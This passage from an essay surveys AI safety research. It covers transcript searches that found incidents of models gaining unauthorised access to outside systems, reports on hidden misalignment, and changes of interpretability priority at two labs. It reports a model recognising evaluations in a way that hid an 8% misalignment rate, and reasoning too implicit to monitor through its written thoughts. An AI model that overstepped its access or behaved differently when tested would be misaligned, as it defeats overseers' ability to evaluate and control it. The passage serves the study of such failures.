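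Searching records of what models have done covers more situations, but it is easy to miss some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first stage had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It is much better evidence than a template could provide, although it covers only situations that had already occurred.

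Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several arguments that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. These draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, details of how the current models were trained, and tests of those models. The report deals separately with misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and acknowledges that it may be harder to find than the company expects.

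### Changes of priority at two laboratories

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already been useful. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests meant to track the real goal.

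Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a misalignment rate of 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They corrected a misleading safety test without fully understanding how the model recognised it.

The team also drew on its own work improving sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now think they learned little from this measure about whether the features were useful. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false.

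One proposed test for a proxy task is whether success on it would make researchers more confident of progress towards the real goal. By that standard, recovering the known indirect object identification (IOI) heads is a poor proxy for understanding a deployed model.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues do not argue that ambitious reverse engineering is useless or should stop. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised Nanda's view more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead".

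Replying to the post, a researcher named Richard argued that important scientific advances often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, for instance, could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Requiring research to pay off within ten years might rule out the most valuable work. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from small steps, and that such steps could greatly reduce the risks from AI without solving alignment.

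Richard's argument supports basic science in general more than it supports complete reverse engineering. Cammarata's essay on neurons supports reverse engineering more directly, because it implies that some of the past difficulty came from the choice of units. Even if that is right, we still wouldn't know whether a mechanism found on one set of prompts operates on another.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

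One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants better ways to monitor activations directly. Another reason is that more and more incidents need investigation, including the one at the UK institute. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context influenced its decision.

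Someone investigating such an incident is asking about one particular transcript, so they cannot choose a convenient sentence template. Anthropic's team has put a lot of effort into this work and continues to study the basic science of how models think and generalise.
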